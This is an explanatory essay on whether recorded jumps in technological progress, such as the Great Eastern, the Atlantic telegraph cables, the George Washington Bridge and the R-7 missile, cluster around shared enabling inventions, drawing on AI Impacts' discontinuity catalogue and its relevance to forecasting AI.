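# Whether Recorded Jumps in Technology Cluster Around Shared Enabling Inventions

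## The record of jumps and what would count as a cluster

A discontinuity in technological progress, or jump, is a single advance that takes some measured quantity far beyond its earlier trend. Progress mostly comes in small steps, such as slightly larger ships or slightly longer bridges, so anyone who plots the records can roughly predict the next one. The first nuclear weapons broke such a pattern in 1945. According to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the power of explosives per unit weight had taken about a thousand years to rise from half that of TNT to about twice, and the new bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

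Some inventions are used in many fields. Cheap steel went into ships, bridges and towers, and rockets carried both warheads and scientific instruments. When an enabling invention like these arrives, several quantities that otherwise have little in common might jump within a few years of each other. Alternatively, each jump might have its own local cause, with any closeness in dates due to luck. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a list of dated jumps, which the research project AI Impacts has compiled.

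AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in April 2020, is a catalogue of abrupt progress in technology. Its primary authors, Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted to know whether AI would be likely to jump on its way to human-level ability, which people in the field disagreed about. They hoped the history of other technologies would provide a baseline. According to the magazine Discover, researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts, which would pay between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example of abrupt progress.

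Whether jumps cluster matters for AI because AI may itself be an enabling invention, and a jump in AI could then show up in many measures at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) includes a related argument that a very important new technology would generally also raise some broader quantity that people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

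The catalogue covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Each trend follows one metric, such as the longest bridge span, the highest altitude reached by a man-made object, the number of American deaths from syphilis or the rating of the best chess program. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and found 88 jumps in 20 of them and none in the other 18. One event can move several metrics, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events. Of the 88 jumps, 73 are in sixteen trends that AI Impacts classed as "product features", meaning characteristics of a usable object that fall well short of its whole purpose, such as the height of a building or the tonnage of a ship.

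### How to measure a jump

The researchers expressed the size of every jump in years, which makes it possible to compare a bridge with a bomb. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. For each date they took the best result that they could confirm. At each new record they then decided which stretch of the past counted as the trend so far, and whether that stretch looked linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year). The average progress between the first and last points of the stretch gave them the earlier rate. In the linear case the rest is arithmetic:

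earlier rate = (last record − starting value) ÷ years between them

size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier rate − years since the last record

For exponential trends, the same formulas apply to the logarithms of the values. A result of at least ten years counts as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years counts as a large discontinuity. The researchers did not measure points with fewer than two earlier points, because there was no trend to depart from.

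One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without any resistance once they are cold enough. The metric is the highest temperature at which any known material does so. The record began in 1911 with mercury, which superconducts below 4.15 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 it had reached 35 K, a rise of 30.85 K in 75 years, or about 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 K, 58 K higher. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the jump is 140 years, the figure given in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

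Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once has not jumped. A later superconductor record does not count as a jump for the same reason. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports a material that works at minus 190 degrees Fahrenheit (about 150 K), which beat by some 17 K a record that had stood for more than thirty years. AI Impacts put the rate of progress since the mid-1980s at 5.7 K a year, so a gain of 17 K is about three years' progress, and it took about ten times that long.

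The choice between a straight line and an exponential curve can matter even more. If the researchers had treated the superconductor trend up to 1986 as exponential, its growth would have been a little under 3 per cent a year, and the jump to 93 K would have measured about 33 years, too little to count as large. They tended to treat a trend as linear if it did not bend upwards, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They did not usually look for other kinds of curve that fit better. This affects ship size most, because the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a definite date. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the usual curves, but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

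The researchers' rule for starting a new trend also affects the count of jumps. When a trend suddenly sped up, they waited for two fast points in a row and began a new trend at the third. The second fast point was therefore still compared with the old, slower rate, and could easily be counted as another jump.

### The robust events

Since a sparse or noisy trend will produce large numbers by chance, a researcher also judged whether each jump lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Those that did are called robust discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, at 62.5 metres, followed about seven thousand years in which the tallest structures had gone from five metres to thirteen, and Grace counted it as robust. The Meidum pyramid, built soon after, also measured as a jump of more than a thousand years, but she did not count it as robust because the trend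 after Djoser was unclear.

Only 20 of the 88 jumps passed, and they came from 15 events. Ten of these events were large as well as robust. The table lists all 15 by date, with the metric in which each was robust, as AI Impacts gives them.

| Date | Event | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
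| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1860 | HMS Warrior | Size of Royal Navy ships | 10 to 100 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1889 | Eiffel Tower | Tallest existing freestanding structure | 54 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun (German long-range artillery) | Altitude | 227 |
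| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 (British aircraft) | Airspeed | 19 |
| 1957 | R-7 (first intercontinental ballistic missile) | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
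| 1957 | Pellets shot into space | Altitude, after one day of travel | 35 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |
| 2009 | Burj Khalifa | Tallest building | 90 |

The dates are accurate to about a year. For example, AI Impacts' list dates the first intercontinental missile to 1958, but the R-7 made its first successful test in August 1957, and the project's table of payload speeds gives 1957. Grace had corrected enough errors to be sure that more remained. She would not have been surprised if one or two events entered or left the robust list, but a change of more than three would have surprised her.

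Research on innovation raises a harder doubt. "Discontinuity" has several meanings there, including an advance in price or performance so great that no refinement can keep the older technology competitive. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reviewed these definitions and concluded, from studies of how whole fields of technology perform over long periods, that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance. The fields improved exponentially. This contradicts the recorded jumps less than it seems to, because a field can follow an exponential curve over the long run while one record in it arrives some decades early. Some records, such as the height of a tower, are also poor measures of how well builders build. Still, the robust list rests on one person's reading of each graph, without a statistical test. A reader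 who distrusts the extrapolations has reason to distrust the sizes of the jumps, but much less reason to distrust their dates.

### Three conditions

Several events in the table are close together in time, with two in 1858, two in 1918 and 1919, and three in 1956 and 1957. To count as a cluster, jumps must happen close together in time, but they must also trace to one enabling invention and occur in different metric families.

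Tracing a jump to an invention means claiming that the jump would not have come when it did without the invention, not just that the machine used it. Many jumps fail this test because no new invention lies behind them. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) remarked that many of the records for ships and structures seem to have come about mainly because somebody had the money and the desire to build something enormous with existing materials and methods. Two such projects can share a period, or a desire for great size, without having an invention in common.

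A metric family is a group of nearly identical metrics that a single event moves together. AI Impacts followed four rankings of tall structures: the tallest ever, the tallest ever freestanding, the tallest freestanding one still in existence, and the tallest building. These form one family, and bridge spans form another. The requirement is there because an enabling invention is supposed to matter in several uses, and if every jump it produced concerns the height of towers, the jumps are evidence only about towers.

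Closeness in time is a matter of degree, and requiring it can conflict with requiring a common cause. Economists call the most widely useful inventions, such as steam power and electricity, "general purpose technologies". According to *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), these technologies set off cascades of further invention in the sectors that adopt them, but finding the new uses takes time because it involves trial and error. Cheap microchips, for example, led to video games, which created demand for graphics processors, which other industries later used for quite different calculations. The more general an invention is, then, the more its effects may be spread out over time. A strict time limit would exclude much of what one hopes to find, while a loose one would let in coincidences, since most of the jumps date from after 1800 and two of them will often fall in the same decade by accident.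 A gap of a year or two between jumps is good evidence of clustering if a common cause is also visible, but a gap of half a century is hardly evidence of it, whatever the cause.

### Sets of jumps that only look like clusters

The most common false cluster is a single event counted several times. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, appears in the catalogue as three jumps of 1,465 years each, in the speed of passengers, military payloads and messages across the Atlantic. The figures are the same because all three crossed the ocean by the same means until 1858, when the telegraph began to carry messages. Passengers and weapons continued to share a means of transport until the R-7 missile in 1957. Jumps can also be multiplied by defining new metrics. If explosive power per gram has jumped, then so has explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb, which AI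 Impacts gives as an example of a metric too close to a known one to be worth investigating. Grace preferred to count events because there is no limit to the number of similar trends one could define.

A run of jumps in a single metric can be easier to mistake for a cluster, because it may meet every condition except that the jumps come from different families. Three of the four jumps in superconducting temperature came in 1986 and 1987. All three materials were cuprates, ceramics containing copper and oxygen, and chemists reached the later ones by following up the first. The jumps therefore shared a discovery and came close together, but they were all in one metric. The run reflects a change of pace in one field, and it is longer partly because of the rule about waiting for a third fast point before starting a new trend. Changes of pace and jumps go together in much of the catalogue. On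 a quick look, Grace counted fifteen trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 are also a pair within one metric, even if they are connected with the ships of those years as well.

Some jumps share only a date. In 1884 the steamship Oregon crossed the Atlantic about ten years ahead of the trend in speed, and the Washington Monument, a stone obelisk, became the tallest structure ever built, more than a century ahead of a very slow trend in height. These jumps are in different families, and a liner and an obelisk are so unlike that no one would propose an invention that explains both. A coincidence is much easier to mistake for a cluster when two machines share a component or material.

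### How broadly to name an invention

The most awkward part of the definition is the word "one", because whether two jumps come from one invention depends on what a person counts as an invention.

The number of events in a cluster depends on how broadly the enabling invention is defined. The R-7 missile and the pellets, both of 1957, form a cluster if the invention is "the rocket", because they share it and belong to different families. The R-7 was a jump in the speed of payloads across an ocean, and the pellets were a jump in altitude. If the invention is instead the particular engine design that drove the R-7, the missile stands alone, because no other jump in the catalogue came from that engine. "Reaction propulsion", meaning thrust from gas that an engine throws out backwards, covers jet engines as well as rockets, so it adds the Fairey Delta 2, a jet aircraft, to make three events in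 two years. "Using hot gas to push things" would add the Paris Gun of 1918 and, read loosely, the steamship Oregon, for a total of five.

Lawyers have also disagreed about what counts as the same invention. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argued that almost every significant technology had several inventors who arrived at it independently and at nearly the same time. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011) that his history of the automobile contained no evidence that different people had simultaneously made any one precisely defined invention, and they challenged him to produce a case. Both sides could be right, since many people were inventing "the car" in the same years but perhaps no two of them were inventing the same ignition system. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell describes an article which found that no single definition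 of "the invention" could serve every purpose in the rules on inventorship. The economic definition of a general purpose technology quoted in *Deep learning, deep change?* is no stricter. It allows for "clusters of related technologies", so one can draw the boundary of the technology around whatever happened to jump together.

No rule removes the problem, but one precaution that limits it is to choose the level of description on technical grounds before looking at the dates. Korzekwa's usage offers a workable middle level. He reserves "new method" for something like releasing energy from nuclear instead of chemical reactions, and elsewhere describes devices that demonstrate "a new principle of operation". By that standard, the rocket is at about the right level. A single engine design is too narrow because it refines a principle that engineers already had, and "hot gas" is too broad because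 a gun and a steam engine do not work in the same way.

The other precaution is to count every case that a broad name covers, including those without a jump. Anyone who credits iron with the Great Eastern and the Eiffel Tower must also account for the many iron ships and buildings that stayed on trend. A broader name covers more of these cases, which weakens the claim that the invention caused the jumps.

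Some cases remain borderline despite both precautions. A jet engine takes oxygen from the surrounding air, while a rocket carries its own. The jet-powered Fairey Delta 2 belongs with the missile and the pellets that followed it a year later only if jets and rockets count as two forms of one invention.

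## Iron, steel and the Atlantic telegraph, 1858 to 1931

The list of robust jumps is empty for about 4,500 years after the Pyramid of Djoser, and then has four events within eight years. The steamship Great Eastern and the first Atlantic telegraph cable both date from 1858, HMS Warrior from 1860 and the second cable from 1866. Both ships had iron hulls, and the Great Eastern laid the second cable. The Eiffel Tower of 1889 was also built of iron, and the skyscrapers and suspension bridge completed in New York between 1908 and 1931 used steel. If a cheap building metal can raise several records at once, we would expect to see it in these jumps.

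### Iron ships

The Great Eastern began as a plan for trade with Australia. According to History of the Atlantic Cable's *Great Eastern*, investors formed the Eastern Steam Navigation Company in 1851 to profit from the gold rush there, but the government gave the mail contract to a rival. The company had no business until the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel proposed a ship that could steam to Australia and back without taking on coal.

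Brunel built large steamships because they could carry more coal relative to the power they needed. A ship's capacity grows with the cube of its length, while the power it needs grows with about the square, so a ship twice as long, wide and deep has eight times the room for coal but needs only about four times the power. Brunel was the first person to grasp this, according to *I’ll Put a Girdle Round the Earth in Forty Minutes*, American Heritage's history of the Atlantic cable.

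Iron made the Great Eastern's size possible. The ship was 692 feet long and had a double hull of riveted iron plates. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* cites the frigates Mersey and Orlando, the longest wooden warships the Royal Navy ever had, which were only 335 feet long. The strain of heavy engines in a long wooden hull opened the Mersey's seams.

Shipbuilders were already using iron hulls before 1858. The iron liner Persia, the largest ship in the world in 1855, was only slightly bigger than the largest wooden warships. The Great Eastern mainly required more ambition from Brunel and more money from his shareholders, and the money kept running out. The shipbuilder, John Scott Russell, stopped paying his creditors in February 1856 with three-quarters of the work on the hull still to do. The launch took three months and cost £170,000, a third of Brunel's estimate for the whole ship,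 and nearly bankrupted the company.

The Great Eastern lost money as a liner, and nobody copied it. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* gives 10,499 gross tons for the City of Paris of 1889, compared with the Great Eastern's 18,915, and no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's tonnage until 1901. If iron had suddenly made such ships worth building, rival owners would probably have ordered some within a few years. Iron made the jump possible, but most of its size came from one engineer's judgement, which other shipowners did not share.

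HMS Warrior is a better case for iron as the cause. In 1859 France launched the Gloire, an armoured ship with a wooden hull. Britain responded with Warrior and its sister ship Black Prince, the first warships to combine armour with an iron hull. Warrior's tonnage was 6,039, compared with 4,236 for its largest predecessor, which put it 77 years ahead of the trend. It was 59 years ahead in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The iron hull and the jump in size appeared in the same ship, although Britain built it when it did largely because of the Gloire.

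Grace remarked, half in jest, that jumps seem likelier "when Isambard Kingdom Brunel is somehow involved", and credited him with designing Warrior, which she called an earlier ship with a non-robust jump. But Isaac Watts, the Royal Navy's chief constructor, designed Warrior, which came two years after the Great Eastern, and AI Impacts' own list counts its jump as robust. The confusion may have come from Scott Russell, who built the Great Eastern and argued within the navy for iron warships during the 1850s. Some writers have called Warrior a "Russell ship", so he may have had a role in both vessels.

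Even if the ships were closely connected, they would not form a cluster, because they belong to one metric family. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it measured the Great Eastern against the Royal Navy's largest warships, the series in which Warrior jumped. If that series had included the Great Eastern, Warrior would not have set a record, because it had only about a quarter of the Great Eastern's tonnage.

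### A curve that nearly removes the ship jumps

The figure of about 400 years for the Great Eastern is based on the assumption that warships had grown by a steady percentage each year. The tonnage of the largest warship rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43 per cent a year. At that rate, reaching the Great Eastern's 22,990 would have taken 419 years. It took three years, so the jump is 416 years.

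In fact the warships grew faster and faster. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell along a roughly straight line:

1 ÷ tonnage³ = a − b × year

Here a and b are constants. As the left-hand side approaches zero, the tonnage approaches infinity. A line through the left-hand values for 1637 and 1855 reaches zero in 1869. The resulting tonnage curve passes 22,990 tons less than a month before it goes to infinity. The Great Eastern was therefore about eleven years early, and no ship launched in 1858, whatever its size, could have been much earlier than that.

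This built-in ceiling makes the hyperbola a poor measure of jumps in the years just before 1869. The curve also failed soon afterwards, since ships took some forty years to outgrow the Great Eastern. It does capture the acceleration, though, which a steady percentage growth rate since 1637 misses. One compromise is to assume steady percentage growth but calculate the rate only from the years since 1832, when the largest warships were growing by about 1.6 per cent a year. The table compares the results for tonnage.

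| Assumed earlier trend | Great Eastern | Warrior |
|---|---|---|
| Steady percentage growth since 1637 | 416 years | 77 years |
| Percentage growth since 1832 | about 110 years | about 22 years |
| Hyperbola | 11 years | 9 years |

Under the compromise, the Great Eastern is still a large jump and Warrior a small one. The size of a jump also depends on which dimension is measured. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, put the Great Eastern about 40 years ahead in length. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, but a modest gain in length produces a large gain in volume.

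### The two cables

The telegraph was already in common use on land, and a cable had crossed the English Channel in 1850. To cross the Atlantic, engineers needed a wire that would stay insulated under more than two miles of water. They insulated it with gutta-percha, a natural plastic from the sap of Asian trees. According to American Heritage, the 1858 cable had a core of seven copper strands, covered by three layers of gutta-percha, a layer of hemp and an outer armour of iron wire.

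Cyrus Field, an American who had made a fortune in paper, led the fundraising. In 1856 investors, most of them British business houses, subscribed £350,000 within days. Britain and the United States both promised subsidies, though the American bill passed by a single vote. The first expedition, in 1857, lost its cable after 335 miles. The cable failed three more times in June 1858. On the next attempt, two warships laid cable in opposite directions from the middle of the ocean, and on 5 August they reached Ireland and Newfoundland with it intact.

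The 1858 Atlantic cable barely worked. Queen Victoria's 99-word greeting to President Buchanan took sixteen and a half hours to transmit, and the cable failed within a month. Field had promised his backers a service in 1857, so the manufacturers began before anyone had tested the design properly. The company's electrician, a surgeon named Edward Whitehouse, then applied at least 2,000 volts to the line, which probably helped to ruin insulation that was already faulty.

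The cable still carried short messages faster than any ship. A 140-character message crossed at the equivalent of about 455 knots, while the fastest steamers averaged about 14. The steamers' record speed had risen by about 0.21 knots a year since the early 1840s, and at that rate they would have needed more than two thousand years to match the cable. Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

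The jump was a threshold crossing, in which a technology that has been improving elsewhere first becomes good enough to count in a metric that another technology led. Telegraph signals had long been faster than ships, but they could not count in a record of transatlantic message speed until a cable crossed the ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that its researchers expected such a narrow metric to be prone to jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance, and found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has not yet corrected some errors on that page, but considers this conclusion likely to stand.

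The next working cable came eight years later, mostly because money and confidence were lacking. Another expensive cable, through the Red Sea, had also failed. The British government had guaranteed interest payments on that cable whether or not it worked, and would now support an Atlantic line only if it worked. The American Civil War made it harder to raise money in New York.

The delay gave engineers time to absorb the work of William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. His "law of squares" states that the signalling speed of a given cable falls with the square of its length, so a cable ten times as long carries signals at a hundredth of the speed. The remedy is a thicker conductor. Whitehouse had denied the law and concluded that a thin wire might even be better. The new cable had a core three times as large, with more insulation. The first attempt to lay it, in 1865, failed when the cable broke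 about three-quarters of the way across, but the 1866 expedition succeeded in a fortnight. A short message now crossed about 78 times as fast as in 1858.

### Whether the ship helped the cable

Grace doubted that the jumps in ship size and message speed were connected. The prospect of laying cables might have helped to pay for the Great Eastern, but she had never heard that anyone intended the ship for that use. The 1858 cable was laid without the Great Eastern, so she thought the next cable, though about twice as heavy, probably didn't strictly need such a ship. The best common factor she could suggest was that Britain at the time may have been unusually hospitable to "solitary technological dreamers" with expensive projects.

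The dates support her on the first point. Brunel's company signed the contract for the ship in December 1853, and Field began to pursue an Atlantic cable only in early 1854. Brunel did take an interest later, when the Great Eastern was already afloat. *The Great Eastern's Transatlantic Cable* (2022), from the trust that looks after his SS Great Britain, mentions his drawings of a "cable vessel" from about 1858 and a letter in which Field asked him how much the stern of a steamship rises and falls in the Atlantic.

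Her second point is only partly right. Two warships shared the load in 1858, and one of them, the Agamemnon, nearly sank in a storm with about 1,300 tons of cable in its hold and another 250 tons on deck. The 1865 cable was 2,600 miles long and weighed about one and three-quarter tons a mile, or some 4,500 tons in all, though accounts of the loaded Great Eastern put the figure at 7,000. Several warships could perhaps have shared it, with more splices in mid-ocean, but only the Great Eastern could carry all of it. The journalist W. H. Russell, who was on board, thought that stowage would otherwise have been "very embarrassing", which then meant very difficult.

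The ship's capacity therefore had some effect on the cable's signalling speed, because a thicker core carried signals faster but weighed more. It cannot explain much of the jump, since a core three times as large does not make signals 78 times as fast. Most of the improvement probably came from replacing a defective cable with a sound one.

The Great Eastern's commercial failure may have helped as much as its size did, because the owners of a profitable liner would hardly have accepted the terms on which the ship was chartered. In 1864 Daniel Gooch, a railway chairman, and his partners bought it for £25,000, when its materials alone were worth about £100,000. They chartered it to the cable's manufacturer for £50,000 in shares instead of cash, and according to American Heritage they offered to charge nothing if the cable failed.

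Grace was right that neither jump explains the other, but the ship probably made the 1866 cable easier to lay and brought it forward. That links one ship to one cable, whereas a cluster requires a common cause. The two jumps of 1858 lack even that link. The builders had expected to finish the Great Eastern's hull and engines by October 1855, and Field had planned to open his line in 1857, so two unrelated delays put both jumps in 1858. Some pairs of jumps will fall in the same year by chance anyway. Grace's dreamers fit the evidence rather well, since Brunel and Field both talked investors into enormous, untried projects, but the investors' willingness to fund them doesn't count as a shared enabling invention.

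### From wrought iron to steel

Steel is iron with a small, controlled amount of carbon, and it is stronger than the wrought iron of the Great Eastern's hull. In the 1850s it was still scarce. History of the Atlantic Cable records that the forge that made the ship's 40-ton crankshaft had to build new furnaces, failed twice, and charged £100 a ton. A decade later, the supplier of steel wire for the 1865 cable had to make 1,600 tons in fourteen months at a mill that had been producing 400 tons a year. Henry Bessemer had announced a far cheaper way to make steel in 1856, which burned off the carbon by blowing air through molten iron, and open-hearth furnaces followed in the 1860s. But builders of large structures took decades to switch, so cheap steel does not explain the jumps in ships and cables from 1858 to 1866.

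The Eiffel Tower does not either. It is a lattice of wrought iron (World Economic Forum, 2019), and at 300 metres it was 131 metres taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives two very different sizes for this gain. The tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, whose height had risen slowly since prehistory. It was 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures then in existence. Some of the tallest old spires had been lost by then, and between 1874 and 1884 their successors had raised this lower record by about 2.2 metres a year. Grace accepted only the smaller jump as robust. By 1889 engineers had worked with wrought iron on a huge scale for at least thirty years, and the tower was built for that year's world's fair in Paris.

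Cheap steel helped make skyscrapers possible. A steel frame carries the weight of the floors and walls, so the walls at street level can be thin. Safe passenger lifts made the upper floors worth renting. In an article on New York's early skyscrapers, Barr (2017) argues that builders had overcome the main technical barriers by 1890. The jumps in height came almost twenty years later, with the Singer Building (187 metres) in 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower (213 metres) in 1909.

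AI Impacts measured these jumps at 383 and 320 years, but those figures reflect the slow earlier trend more than the towers themselves. In the 668 years up to 1889, the record for buildings rose from 140 metres to only 167.5. New York's office buildings, by contrast, gained more than three metres a year, from 79 metres for the Tribune Building of 1875 to 187 for the Singer Building. Grace did not count either jump as robust.

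Once tall buildings were feasible, their height depended on what owners wanted and what cities allowed. Vertical Urbanism, a website on tall buildings, points out that Chicago capped its buildings at 130 feet in 1893, while New York set no such limit. New York companies had found that a very tall headquarters was good advertising. Chicago had the same steel and lifts, but its buildings set no height records under the cap.

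### New York in 1931

Of all the jumps in this period, the George Washington Bridge and the Empire State Building come closest to a cluster, because they belong to different families but both used steel and opened in New York in 1931.

The George Washington Bridge is the more impressive of the two. Its main span is 3,501 feet, about 1.9 times the previous record of 1,850 feet. *Structure* magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* slightly exaggerates in putting it at over twice any earlier suspension span. The record had grown by about 12 feet a year from 1826 to 1929, so the jump equals 132 years of growth at that rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* warns that neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fits the history of bridges well, and that the sizes of the jumps depend on the choice of trend. This jump and four others held up under every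 alternative the researchers tried, though Grace thought that only this one clearly stood out.

Steel helped, because each main cable contains 26,474 wires and by the 1920s manufacturers could draw longer, more uniform wire. The more distinctive advance was in theory. Engineers had usually stiffened suspended decks with deep trusses to limit bending under traffic. The French engineer Claude Navier had observed in 1823 that longer and heavier spans need less stiffening, because their own weight resists distortion. Deflection theory, a method of calculating how the cables and deck move together under a load, allowed the bridge's engineer, Othmar Ammann, to take this idea much further. He made the deck 12 feet deep, about a 350th of the span, when the usual proportion of a 60th would have required nearly 60 feet.

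The demand for the bridge came from cars. Earlier plans for crossing the Hudson had called for heavy railway bridges, but a bridge for motor traffic could be lighter, and tolls could repay its cost. The Port of New York Authority, which two state governments had set up in 1921, forecast eight million vehicles a year and built the bridge for less than its $55 million budget.

The Empire State Building involved no comparable advance in theory. It rose to 381 metres, against 319 for the Chrysler Building, which had held the record for just over a year. The builders overtook the Chrysler after 13 months of construction, according to Smithsonian magazine. Both towers came out of a building boom in which owners competed openly for height. The jump is 19 years among structures and 10 among buildings, and Grace did not count it as robust.

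The two projects shared a rich, growing city and a steel industry that could supply both, but no new invention. New York had been building steel-framed towers for about forty years, and deflection theory is no use in designing an office block. There is some evidence that the wave of construction extended beyond New York's boom. American Scientist's *New and Future Bridges* notes that the Bayonne Bridge, between Staten Island and New Jersey, became the world's longest arch in 1931, and that the Sydney Harbour Bridge, completed the next year, had an arch only two feet shorter. That might reflect a general maturing of steel construction, but the jumps would then be a late product of steel, some 75 years after Bessemer's announcement.

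### One metal over seventy-three years

If the enabling invention is "structural iron and steel", the group includes two ships, four towers and a bridge (counting the jumps that Grace did not find robust) and covers three metric families. It spans 73 years, with gaps of 29, 19 and 22 years between its main episodes. Choosing a narrower invention shortens the period but loses the variety. Iron hulls account for two jumps in ship size in two years, and the steel frame accounts for three early jumps in skyscraper height over 23 years. The two telegraph cables, eight years apart and in a single metric, form a separate group because insulated copper made them work, and their iron and steel wire only protected it.

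The jumps therefore appear to be spread over a long period, with a few tight groups, none of which meets all three conditions for a cluster. Economists would expect roughly this spread from a general purpose technology, because its users need time to find out what it is good for. It is harder to show that the metal caused the jumps at all, since builders also used it for many records that stayed on trend.

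Bridges are the clearest example. Around 1826, thirty years before Bessemer's steelmaking process, average growth in the record span rose from a quarter of a foot a year to 35 feet a year. Steel later replaced iron in the longest bridges. The Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 hung from steel wire, and the Forth Bridge of 1890 had an all-steel structure. Both held the record for the longest span, but AI Impacts found no jump in bridge spans between 1869 and 1931.

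## Aeroplanes, jets and rockets, 1919 to 1976

Jumps in flight came in quicker succession than those from iron and steel, which took 73 years to spread through the records for ships, towers and bridges. Three of the fifteen robust events fall within nineteen months in 1956 and 1957: the flight of the British Fairey Delta 2 jet, the first successful test of the R-7 missile, and the firing of small metal pellets from a research rocket. All three involved a jet or rocket engine, and they look more like a cluster than any other group of jumps in the record. Whether they are one depends on why they happened when they did. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, almost forty years earlier, shows the mechanism behind the timing of such jumps most clearly.

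### The Atlantic flight of 1919

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Several crews were preparing to compete for the Daily Mail's large cash prize for the crossing once the war was over. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots. The previous record, set by a passenger liner in 1909, was about 26 knots. Liners had gained 0.22 knots a year since 1841, so a gain of 80 knots equalled about 361 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the ten years it actually took leaves a jump of 351 years. The jump counts for both passengers and military payloads because both still crossed the Atlantic by the same means.

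AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) takes the flight as evidence that jumps tend to accompany fundamentally new technology. But aeroplanes were already sixteen years old in 1919, when they gained enough range to cross an ocean. They did not suddenly become faster that year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump of ten years or more in the official aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976, in 1956.

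The flight was a threshold crossing, like the telegraph cable of 1858. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Grace calculated that if it had crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a jump. Between that aeroplane and the Vimy, aircraft speed rose by about 5 knots a year, so each year that aeroplanes lacked the range to cross added almost 22 years to the eventual jump. Sixteen such years, plus the original six-year lead, account for the full 351-year jump.

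The Atlantic is an unusually sharp threshold because it has so few places to stop on the way, as The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* points out. An aeroplane that could fly three-quarters of the distance did not count. A metric based on the longest non-stop flight would have included the intermediate steps, and 1919 might have looked unremarkable.

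Aircraft later made two smaller jumps in the same metrics, with the Focke-Wulf Condor in 1938 (19 years) and the Lockheed Constellation in 1945 (25 years). Grace did not count either as robust because the trend for aeroplanes had only a few data points by then.

### Why the first missile had to be a jump

The Soviet Union tested the R-7 missile in August 1957. The speed record for long-range delivery of military payloads was then still the Constellation's 288 knots, and aircraft had been gaining about 18 knots a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7's average speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The speed is uncertain, but even 5,000 knots would have been a jump of about 250 years.

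In fact, any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in 1957 would have been a jump of more than a century. Such a missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts, like a thrown stone, so its speed determines how far it goes. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assumes the best launch angle of 45 degrees,

distance = 2 × (horizontal speed)² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, of about 1,600 miles, the formula gives roughly 7,000 knots. To stay within a hundred years of the trend, a missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km. A slow aeroplane can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel, but a slow missile falls into the sea.

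Rockets were fast for years before they could cross the Atlantic. The German V-2 of the Second World War had a range of about 320 km, which by the same formula implies a horizontal speed of about 2,400 knots. That was about fourteen times the transatlantic record in 1944, but crossing the Atlantic would have required eight times the range, and therefore almost three times the speed. The 1957 jump thus includes more than a decade of progress in rocketry that had not shown up in the transatlantic record. Grace thought that someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and the range required implied a speed far above the existing record.

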